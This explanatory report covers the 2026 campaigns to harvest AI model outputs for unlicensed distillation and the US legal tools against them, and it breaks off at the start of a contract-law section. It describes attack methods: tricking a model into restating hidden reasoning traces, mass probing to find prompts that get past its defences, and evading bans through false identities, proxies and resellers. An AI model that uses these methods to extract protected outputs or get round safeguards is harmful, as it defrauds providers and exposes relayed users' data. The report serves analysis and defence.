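# Legal and technical limits on stopping large-scale harvesting of AI model outputs

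## What is being harvested, by whom and through which channels?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models on their own computers and sell access to them. Customers type into an app or use software to send requests through an API (the interface that carries requests to a model and returns its answers), and they pay by subscription or by volume. Customers receive the model's answers but not the model itself. The answers of a strong model are good training material for a weaker one. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

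Providers' terms of service usually forbid customers to build competing models this way. Distillation is unlicensed if the provider has forbidden it or never authorised it, and a harvester is anyone who collects outputs in bulk for unlicensed distillation. In 2026, American providers and the US government accused several Chinese AI companies of harvesting on a very large scale. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives figures for five campaigns, which total about 190 million exchanges (an exchange is one request and its answer). Whether law or engineering can stop this depends a good deal on what harvesters take, how they get it and how much they need.

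### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants a small model to get better at arithmetic problems. The developer asks the teacher how much twelve pens cost if a shop sells them at three for $2. The teacher answers that twelve pens make four groups of three, that each group costs $2, and that the total is $8. The developer stores the prompt and the answer together as one training pair. In training, the student receives the prompt and computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Wherever the student gave a low probability to the fragment the teacher wrote, the training procedure adjusts the student's internal numbers to make that fragment more likely. One pair changes almost nothing, but a large and varied collection gets the student to set out solutions much as the teacher does.

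The word "distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. The traditional method trained the student on the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible outputs, as Bahrad Sokhansanj explains in the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). In the pen example, the student would learn that the teacher gave "8" a probability of, say, 97% and how it spread the other 3%, which is more information per example than the answer alone. An ordinary customer of a closed model gets only the text, so harvesters mostly work with pairs of prompts and answers.

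Harvesters can also use the teacher to grade the student's work. The student attempts a problem several times, the teacher scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushes the student towards the kinds of answers that scored well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company's first disclosure, published on 23 February, reports that DeepSeek's traffic included grading tasks of this kind, in which Claude, Anthropic's model, scored answers against a rubric. Harvesters also have the teacher write problems, since reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of distinct tasks.

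The most prized output is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer. For a division problem, it might include a false start and a check of the division. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranks the extraction of such reasoning among the most urgent forms of unlicensed distillation. Providers therefore hide their traces or show only a summary. In July 2026 Sokhansanj wrote that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full nonpublic reasoning chains. By the end of September, providers had reported such evidence. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, had induced Claude to restate reasoning that the API had returned only as a coded reference. Another company ran more than twelve thousand test requests, each trying a different way to extract the reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority,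 and the company then built a larger campaign on the ones that got through.

The dispute is about permission, scale and the false identities that harvesters use to gain access. Nobody in it objects to distillation itself, and providers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Sokhansanj recounts that Elon Musk, testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, acknowledged that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

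### Why harvesting is not quite scraping

The nearest precedent is web scraping, the automated copying of websites, which has produced two decades of lawsuits and an industry of detection software. The comparison is useful but inexact, because a scraper copies pages that already exist, often ones any visitor can see. A harvester chooses questions that make a model generate new text, pays for the answers and usually has to log in first.

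This gives a provider some advantages that most scraped websites lacked. It has an account name and a payment method, though both may be false, as well as a record of every exchange, and it can refuse to answer. But it bears the computing cost of each answer, and when the harvester uses a stolen card, someone else has to pay. Harvesting also has no fixed end point. A scraper of flight prices is finished once it has them all, but a harvester can keep benefiting as long as the teacher model does anything better than the student model.

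### Four channels

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese lab cannot open an account in its own name. The most direct workaround is to use another name. In February Anthropic said that fraudulent sign-ups most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and startups, and that it had tightened verification there. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, a joint advisory issued by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026, adds that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers, which saves them money. According to Just Security, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

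Cloud platforms are a second channel. Large cloud companies offer other firms' models alongside their own services, and harvesters spread their accounts across these platforms and the model provider's own API. The cloud companies then hold part of the evidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a similar problem with aggregators, services that pass requests on to many different models and automatically obscure who sent them.

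Most of the traffic in Anthropic's reports, though, came through resellers, also known as transfer stations, which are proxy services that sell access to models through accounts they control. They open thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen cards and stolen API keys. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed harvesting with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Alibaba first worked through nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies (services that route traffic through home internet connections so that it looks like ordinary users' traffic). After Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. The same resellers serve several labs, and some of the accounts Alibaba used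 had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax, another Chinese lab, set up its own reseller behind a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to harvest users' exchanges with the models. That inference seems reasonable, although a reseller that sold only models its customers could not legally buy elsewhere might offer a similar selection.

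In the last channel, the harvester has no contact with the provider. Some resellers and third-party apps record their customers' conversations with American models and sell the transcripts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought such transcripts for its distillation pipeline. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct harvesting may be simple enough to stop while these purchases remain elusive. This is plausible because the requests come from real people with real questions, the harvesting happens afterwards on someone else's server, and the buyer may never have accepted the provider's terms.

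Some labs also got prompts from their own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded requests meant for Kimi to Claude, showed its customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who were using outside coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed their saved sessions through Claude to get training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract sessions worth replaying.

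Relaying real customers' requests helps a harvester because customers write more varied prompts than a script does, and their requests look like ordinary use because they are ordinary use. The arrangement was worse for the customers, since the relayed material contained names, email addresses and company data. In one case it also contained surveillance records of a single individual, which a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military had asked "Kimi" to analyse.

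### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after DeepSeek launched its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, TechInformed reports, and on 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. A day later Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract reasoning traces from its Gemini models. Anthropic published its first report on 23 February, describing about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges across three labs. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*), and in September it gave figures for five companies. The table sets out both disclosures. The daily averages are totals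 divided by the number of days, and for Alibaba and Moonshot they assume that harvesting ran through all 92 days from May to July.

| Disclosed | Company | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated | – |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated | – |
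| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | about 1.6 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | about 250,000 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | about 860,000 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | about 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | about 20,000 |

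The September figures total roughly twelve times the February figures, which gives little sign that the first round of bans and publicity deterred anyone. However, Alibaba alone accounts for about four fifths of the September total. The periods covered also differ, and Anthropic did not specify one in February. The counts include only the harvesting Anthropic detected, so better detection would raise them even if harvesting stayed flat.

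An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, and Zhipu used most of them to have Claude clean up material that Zhipu had already harvested. Many of Moonshot's exchanges served paying customers, and Anthropic does not know how many of those Moonshot kept. Alibaba's figure is probably the closest measure of actual harvesting, because its pipeline added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then converted the results into training data.

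OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company saw low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July that fitted one extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The users on 24 and 25 July averaged four prompts each, whereas Alibaba, on its peak day, sent nearly 3 million exchanges from just over 3,500 accounts, or around 850 each. A rule that catches Alibaba's pattern would miss the one OpenAI found.

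OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot and says it is unclear whether the rest is related. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to add any, citing security. Anthropic has given somewhat more detail. In February it said, for instance, that metadata in some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, though outsiders cannot check that either. All the counts come from the companies making the accusations, which have interests of their own. Anthropic's February post, for example, also argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China. This is a reason to treat the figures as one side's evidence, but not enough reason to dismiss them, since three competing providers describe much the same behaviour.

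### The joint advisory and its dates

In the September advisory, three US government agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) endorse the accusations and name six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun. Anthropic's two reports do not mention StepFun. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory describes software that switches automatically to another channel when a provider blocks one, and systems that check the quality of answers for signs of tampering. It calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The agencies advise providers to watch for anomalous accounts and usage, subtly alter answers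 to suspected harvesters, and share intelligence with each other and with cloud companies.

The agencies also list the models that each company distilled, but some of this list cannot be right as written. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. The twelve include GPT-5, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* dates GPT-5's release to August 2025, seven months after R1's launch and after the period the agencies give. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out in September 2025. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model listed, came out in February 2025, a month too late to have been used to train the original R1.

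DeepSeek issued revised versions of both models during 2025, so data from Claude 3.7 could well have gone into a later R1. Even so, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 fall outside the stated period. One plausible explanation is that somebody compiled every American model for which the agencies had evidence of DeepSeek traffic, at any date, and listed them all under DeepSeek's two best-known products.

The entry for Moonshot raises a different doubt. The agencies write that the company extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Noqta (2026) puts K3's release on 16 July 2026, fifteen days after Fable's launch on 1 July, which would leave time for little more than a late round of fine-tuning. Noqta is a shaky source (it names Alibaba among the February labs in place of DeepSeek), and 1 July may have been a relaunch, in which case Moonshot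 had longer. But the claim is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own report from the same month. Anthropic found that the vast majority of Moonshot's relayed requests in its ten-day example went to Opus, an older tier of Claude. It says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and that was Zhipu's, which gave up on Fable because the safeguards spoiled its results. Moonshot might have got Fable transcripts some other way, for example by buying them, but the agencies do not say whether it did.

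The list for Moonshot even includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI gives away for anyone to download and build on.

The providers' own reports are better evidence than the advisory that DeepSeek and Moonshot harvested outputs from American models, and the advisory's errors do not suggest otherwise. But the errors do make the advisory less useful as a record of which outputs were used to train which student model. The agencies need such a record to support their largest claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.

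### The replies

China's government has denied the US accusations. After the White House made its first formal accusation in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called it "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, and China replied that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Martindale reports that by mid-September China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

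The accused companies' side is harder to find. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's report and printed no answer. Moonshot's most useful defence in July came from outside researchers. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes several who pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, while some highlighted K3's technical innovations. The September disclosures have since supplied a good deal of evidence that Moonshot harvested Claude. The researchers' objection holds up better as a point about K3 itself, since a lab can both harvest and innovate, and nobody has published a breakdown of where K3's abilities came from.

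### How much would a defence have to stop?

Making harvesting slower and more expensive could matter a lot if Chinese labs owe most of their progress to it. But if harvesting only slightly improves models they could have built anyway, even a perfect defence would change little and would still inconvenience legitimate customers.

The NSA, CISA and FBI take the first view, writing that distillation is "not a supplement" to these companies' development but "the critical core of it". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, for example, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which suggests that it valued the outputs. But harvested data is cheap compared with the cost of training a frontier model, particularly for a buyer whose reseller pays with stolen cards,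 so a lab might sensibly collect a great deal of it for a modest gain. Anthropic comes closer to direct evidence when it says that Alibaba used the harvested transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it does not say how much they helped.

The White House had taken a different view five months earlier. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that these campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that, according to the memo, the copies do not replicate the full capabilities of the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes Kratsios' argument that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should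 have little confidence in the results.

The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because distillation could be central to how a lab trains and still leave it behind its teacher. DeepSeek's technical report puts its V4 model about three to six months behind the frontier. Uren, who cites the report, thinks chips explain much of the trouble. DeepSeek delayed V4 significantly after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, and went back to Nvidia's. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the harvester obtains and partly on the computing power available to train on them. So a lab short of chips might not be able to use much more data than it already has.

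The sceptics mostly say that the effect is unmeasured, not that it is small. Sokhansanj asks whether distillation meaningfully advances models near the frontier, mainly benefits smaller ones, or makes marginal contributions such as validating performance. His best evidence is that in February Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, against 13 million to MiniMax, although DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. If volume drove quality, one would expect MiniMax's models to be stronger than DeepSeek's.

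That argument now looks weaker. By September Anthropic had counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks, about eighty times the February figure. The new traffic cannot explain V4, which was already out by May, so DeepSeek's earlier strength remains partly unexplained. But Anthropic can observe only the use of Claude, and OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of harvesting OpenAI's models at the same time, so a low count at one provider is weak evidence that DeepSeek harvested little overall.

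An experiment could settle much of this by training the same student model with and without harvested pairs, then varying the number of pairs to see where the gains begin. The harvesters are best placed to run it but have no reason to publish the results. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, study the question. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can deliver significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested, but it did not publish the size of the gains or the number of exchanges.

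The same research bears on safety, which providers increasingly cite in their case against distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, opens by explaining why distillation is a safety issue. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either, and that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student. If this holds up, a provider cannot protect itself by guarding only dangerous topics and leaving harmless ones, such as arithmetic, open to harvesting.

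It also matters a great deal how many "fewer" means. A defence that stopped 99% of Alibaba's requests would still have let through about 1.5 million exchanges, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

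## Is harvesting through user accounts computer fraud?

Harvesters usually log in with usernames, passwords and API keys like other users, rather than breaking in. That makes it hard to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, to them. Congress passed the CFAA in 1984 to protect government and financial computers and has since extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet.

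Lawyers disagree about how useful the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is against harvesting through user accounts, and much depends on how the harvester got the account. Sokhansanj considers the CFAA more promising against mass distillation than intellectual property law. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, expected it to give AI companies only limited recourse. They were writing about companies' terms of use, before the 2026 disclosures, whereas Sokhansanj is considering false accounts and evaded bans.

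### What the statute prohibits

The most relevant provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". People act without authorization if they have no right to use the computer at all, like an outsider who guesses a password. They exceed authorized access if they are allowed to use the computer but take information from a part of it that is closed to them, like an employee who is allowed to open the sales records but finds a way into the payroll files.

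Victims can sue as well. As Judge Smith explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or exceeded authorized access, and obtained information by doing so, causing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, and revenue lost while a service was down. It does not include the harm from a competitor's better model, which is probably what a provider minds most. Prosecutors do not have to prove any loss under this provision, and the crime is a felony if the defendant acted for commercial advantage.

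The same words define the crime and the civil claim, so judges read them cautiously in both. Under the rule of lenity, they should construe a truly ambiguous term in the defendant's favour, even in a dispute over money between two companies.

### Van Buren and the gates

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took a bribe to look up a license plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The lower courts held that he had exceeded his authorized access. In June 2021 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three.

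The argument was partly about the word "so" in the statute, which defines exceeding authorized access as obtaining information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean "in those circumstances", which would bring in any limit set by a workplace policy or private contract. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, took it to mean "by using this computer". The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a summary for members of Congress, gives the Court's illustration. A user who is allowed to open Folder Y commits no crime under the CFAA by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but may commit one by getting into Folder X, which is closed to that user. Barrett called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it.

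*Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, by Ronald Mann, quotes Barrett's warning for the majority that the government's reading would make criminals of "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" who break website rules. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, compared the case to trespass, where permission to enter land for one purpose does not cover another. Providers would have done much better under that rule, since they let customers use their models for many purposes but forbid using them to train a competitor.

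Barrett left open in a footnote whether the gate must be technological, like a password, or whether a contract or policy can close it too. The Congressional Research Service offers several readings. A written rule alone might close an area, so an employee who opened the games folder on a work computer despite an express ban could violate the CFAA even if the folder had no password. Or the test might be mostly technological, with written rules helping to show what a barrier means. A password would then count for less if the company shares it and permits people to use it. The footnote may also preserve older decisions in which a company ended a user's authorization by sending a cease-and-desist letter. Orin Kerr, a computer-crime scholar whom Barrett cited five times, had urged the Court to require a technological barrier, and he says in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer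 crime law* that the decision "doesn't answer everything".

### Revoked permission and other people's credentials

The most helpful precedent for providers is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. That court's rulings bind federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. Power ran a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and during a promotion it caused Facebook messages to go to their friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

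The court held Power liable for what it did after the letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the rule as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even when users willingly shared their credentials. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

The best-known scraping case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, seemed to favor the scraper. hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles and used them to tell employers which of their staff were likely to leave. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter that invoked the CFAA, and hiQ sued. That August a federal judge in San Francisco ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ while the case went on, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019. Shortly after *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court vacated that ruling and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider.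 In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. It reasoned that anyone with a browser could view the profiles, so there was no gate and probably no authorization for LinkedIn to withdraw. The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook had kept its data behind a login.

The court had decided only that hiQ had raised serious enough questions to keep a temporary injunction, and only about public pages, though many people took the ruling to mean that scraping was legal. hiQ had largely stopped operating by the time the trial judge dissolved the injunction in August 2022. In November he ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, in part because its contractors had used fake accounts to look at pages behind the login. He left some of hiQ's defences on the scraping itself for trial. In December the two companies agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent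 ban on its scraping. hiQ also accepted liability under the CFAA for the fake accounts.

The parties never litigated that last point to a decision, so it sets no precedent. Still, harvesters resemble hiQ's contractors much more than its public scraper, because an AI provider's API has no equivalent of a public profile page. The 2022 ruling gives harvesters little help once they need an account.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has gone further in a criminal case. According to Sokhansanj, the defendants in *United States v. Cuomo* entered other people's credentials to get past the authentication gate on a state website that was open to the public, and extracted protected records. The court upheld their CFAA convictions, so a service can be open to everyone and still have a gate for the purposes of the CFAA.

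### Who is doing the accessing?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* raised a question whose answer the earlier cases had mostly assumed. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The case looked much like *Power Ventures*, because Amazon had clearly refused access and Perplexity had kept using password-protected accounts.

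The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026 because Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The judges adopted a technical description from McSherry, Noble and Crocker's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), in which the browser on the user's own machine fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. Smith concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason. Smith also worried that Amazon's theory could make shoppers criminally liable as Perplexity's accomplices.

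The judges confined the ruling to the record before them and said that Perplexity might count as gaining access if it exercised more control over the assistant. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that it did not revoke *Power Ventures*. On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full court, according to Yona (2026). *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September. The case is now back with the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

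None of this helps a lab that sends prompts to Claude from its own machines, since it plainly accesses Anthropic's computers. It also doesn't help Moonshot with the requests it relayed. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, so Moonshot could hardly argue that they were the ones accessing Claude.

Labs that buy through resellers have a better argument, because their computers contact only the reseller's. But the Ninth Circuit treated the person giving the instructions as the one who gains access, and here the lab gives the instructions. The reseller is in a worse position than Perplexity, because it holds the accounts and passes the requests through its own servers. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a maker of ticket-buying software. The facts are murky, but Goldman's reading is that RMG's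 customers operated the software while RMG relayed their requests through its own addresses to avoid blocks. He expects courts to look more closely at what such companies do for their users, with liability beginning at some "undefined and currently invisible line".

The CFAA probably doesn't cover a lab that only buys recorded transcripts. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case that Smith discusses, a browser extension logged data that Facebook had already sent to users and passed it to a marketing firm. The trial judge declined to treat this as access to Facebook's computers. A buyer such as SenseTime is even further removed from accessing the AI provider's computers, unless it arranged the original harvesting.

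### Proving $5,000 of loss

Even a company that spends billions on computing may struggle to prove the $5,000 minimum loss under the CFAA. Ryanair sued Booking.com in Delaware, alleging that Booking.com had used other companies to access the login-only part of Ryanair's website and buy tickets for resale. In July 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA and put Ryanair's loss at exactly $5,000. In January 2025 the judge threw out the verdict because Ryanair had not proved at least that much qualifying loss from the conduct at issue.

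One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but the difficulty is general. Websites buy defences against all bots, while a plaintiff has to show the loss a particular defendant caused. Providers have the same problem when one reseller network serves several labs, because they cannot attribute the full cost of investigating the network to each lab. The law on what counts as a loss is also unsettled. In the Amazon case, the trial judge accepted the hours employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet, but the Ninth Circuit expressly declined to consider the scope of the loss provision.

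Anthropic should be able to meet the threshold against Alibaba, which used thousands of accounts. A few weeks of an investigator's time would be enough if Anthropic recorded what the time was for. A provider might not meet the threshold against a smaller campaign. Including the computing cost of the answers may not help much, because a harvester who paid for them will argue that the provider has already recovered that cost.

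### Five ways to get access

Most of the 2026 campaigns combined several kinds of misconduct, and a court would see them together. This section discusses them separately, from the weakest claim to the strongest, to show what each one adds.

A CFAA claim against a paying customer who only breaks the terms of service is weak. Suppose a developer opens an account in its real name, pays the bill and trains a rival model on the answers. The provider gave this customer access and sent it the answers, and objects only to how the customer used them. This is the Folder Y example in *Van Buren*, where a user who may open a folder doesn't violate the CFAA by doing so for a prohibited purpose. The provider's best reply relies on the footnote in *Van Buren* that leaves open whether contract terms can limit access. It could draft its terms to deny access to anyone building a competing model. I would not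 expect this to work often, because it would let providers turn almost any forbidden purpose into forbidden access by rewording their terms.

The provider has a stronger argument when the harvester obtains hidden reasoning traces. No customer was meant to see them, so the provider could compare tricking the model into restating them to opening a folder that is off limits to the user. The harvester would answer that it sent an ordinary prompt through a channel it was authorized to use, and that a model's tendency to withhold information does not restrict access the way a locked folder does. The statute's wording also poses a problem for the provider, since exceeding authorized access means obtaining information "in the computer", and a restated trace does not exist until the model writes it.

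A provider has a somewhat better claim when the access comes from an excluded country, though this depends on how it enforces the exclusion. If the provider blocks Chinese internet addresses and tells visitors why, a lab in Beijing that comes in through a residential proxy knowingly bypasses a technical barrier. The best counterargument is that the judges in *Power Ventures* said getting around an address block would not be enough on its own, since a blocked user may not know about the block or may think somebody else at the same address caused it. A clear notice answers much of this. But a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore meets no block, so a claim against it again rests on a written rule.

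The provider's claim is moderately strong when the harvester opened an account under a false identity, and much stronger if the lie got it past a real check. *Cuomo* supports the provider. So does hiQ's admission about its fake accounts, though its weight is limited because it came in an agreed judgment. But Mann notes that Barrett included "using a pseudonym on Facebook" among examples of trivial conduct that should not be a federal crime. A harvester could argue that it did nothing worse, since the provider accepted any name with a working email address and card, and a true name would have given it the same access. The *Cuomo* defendants, by contrast, used real people's credentials to reach protected records.

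That defence is stronger for a basic account than for one obtained through the special programmes for students and security researchers that harvesters exploited at Anthropic. If a provider checks applicants' affiliations and would have refused the harvester had it known who was applying, the check looks much more like a gate. The same applies to a lab that Anthropic would have refused under its true name, if Anthropic verifies its customers' identities. Better identity checks would therefore improve a provider's legal position as well as its security.

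A provider has a strong claim against a banned customer who returns under a new name, at least in the Ninth Circuit. *Power Ventures* covers continued access after an explicit refusal, and Sokhansanj singles out efforts to get around a cutoff as conduct that could implicate the CFAA. The ban is also partly technical, because the old login stops working. Alibaba's move to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic closed the first looks like a good example of returning after a ban.

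The harvester's best defense is that the provider banned an account, not a company. Facebook wrote to Power directly, whereas a provider that closes an account in an invented name may not have told any identifiable party to stay away. A formal letter revoking permission for the lab and anyone acting for it would answer most of that defense and cost very little. The harvester could then cite *Van Buren* and argue that a letter is not a technical barrier and that the sign-up page remains open to everyone. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* argues instead that a cease-and-desist letter should have the same legal force as a password. The Supreme Court has not settled the point, but *Power Ventures* remains good law in California.

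The claim is strongest for stolen API keys. A key works like a password, and neither the provider nor the key's owner gave the thief permission to use it. Even a strictly technological reading of *Van Buren* covers this, because the thief is the kind of outside hacker the statute was meant to catch. The CFAA also separately punishes trafficking in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud, which could reach a reseller of stolen keys.

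The statute requires intentional access, so a lab that bought cheap access from a reseller can still argue that it did not know which requests ran on stolen keys. The provider would need evidence that the lab knew, such as messages with the reseller, and would have to connect particular requests to particular keys.

### Wire fraud and stolen cards

Prosecutors can avoid the argument about authorization by charging wire fraud, which is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using electronic communications. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts read it to cover "dishonest methods" such as trickery. A lab that lies about its identity to buy a service it could not otherwise get is a plausible defendant, even if it pays full price. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the wire fraud convictions of a contractor and its manager who had lied to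 win public painting contracts, and held that prosecutors need not prove an intent to cause economic loss. The harvester could still argue that a model's answers are not "property", but the computing time that the provider sells by the token seems more likely to qualify.

Payment with stolen cards is a simpler case, because federal law makes it a crime to use stolen payment cards or account numbers, knowingly and with intent to defraud, to obtain $1,000 or more of value in a year. The definition also includes account access codes that can be used to obtain services, so it may cover stolen API keys. Neither offence gives the provider a direct right to sue, so it would have to persuade prosecutors to act, and many suspects are abroad. The reseller that paid with the cards is the easiest defendant to charge. Charging the lab would again require proof that it knew how its supplier was paying.

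## Can a provider enforce its terms of service as a contract?

A contract claim avoids most of the argument about whether the harvester entered a closed part of a computer, because the claim rests on a broken promise. LinkedIn finally beat hiQ this way. To win, the provider must prove that the harvester agreed to its terms, persuade a judge that federal copyright law doesn't preempt the claim, and show a measurable loss that its own contract allows it to recover.

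### What the clauses forbid

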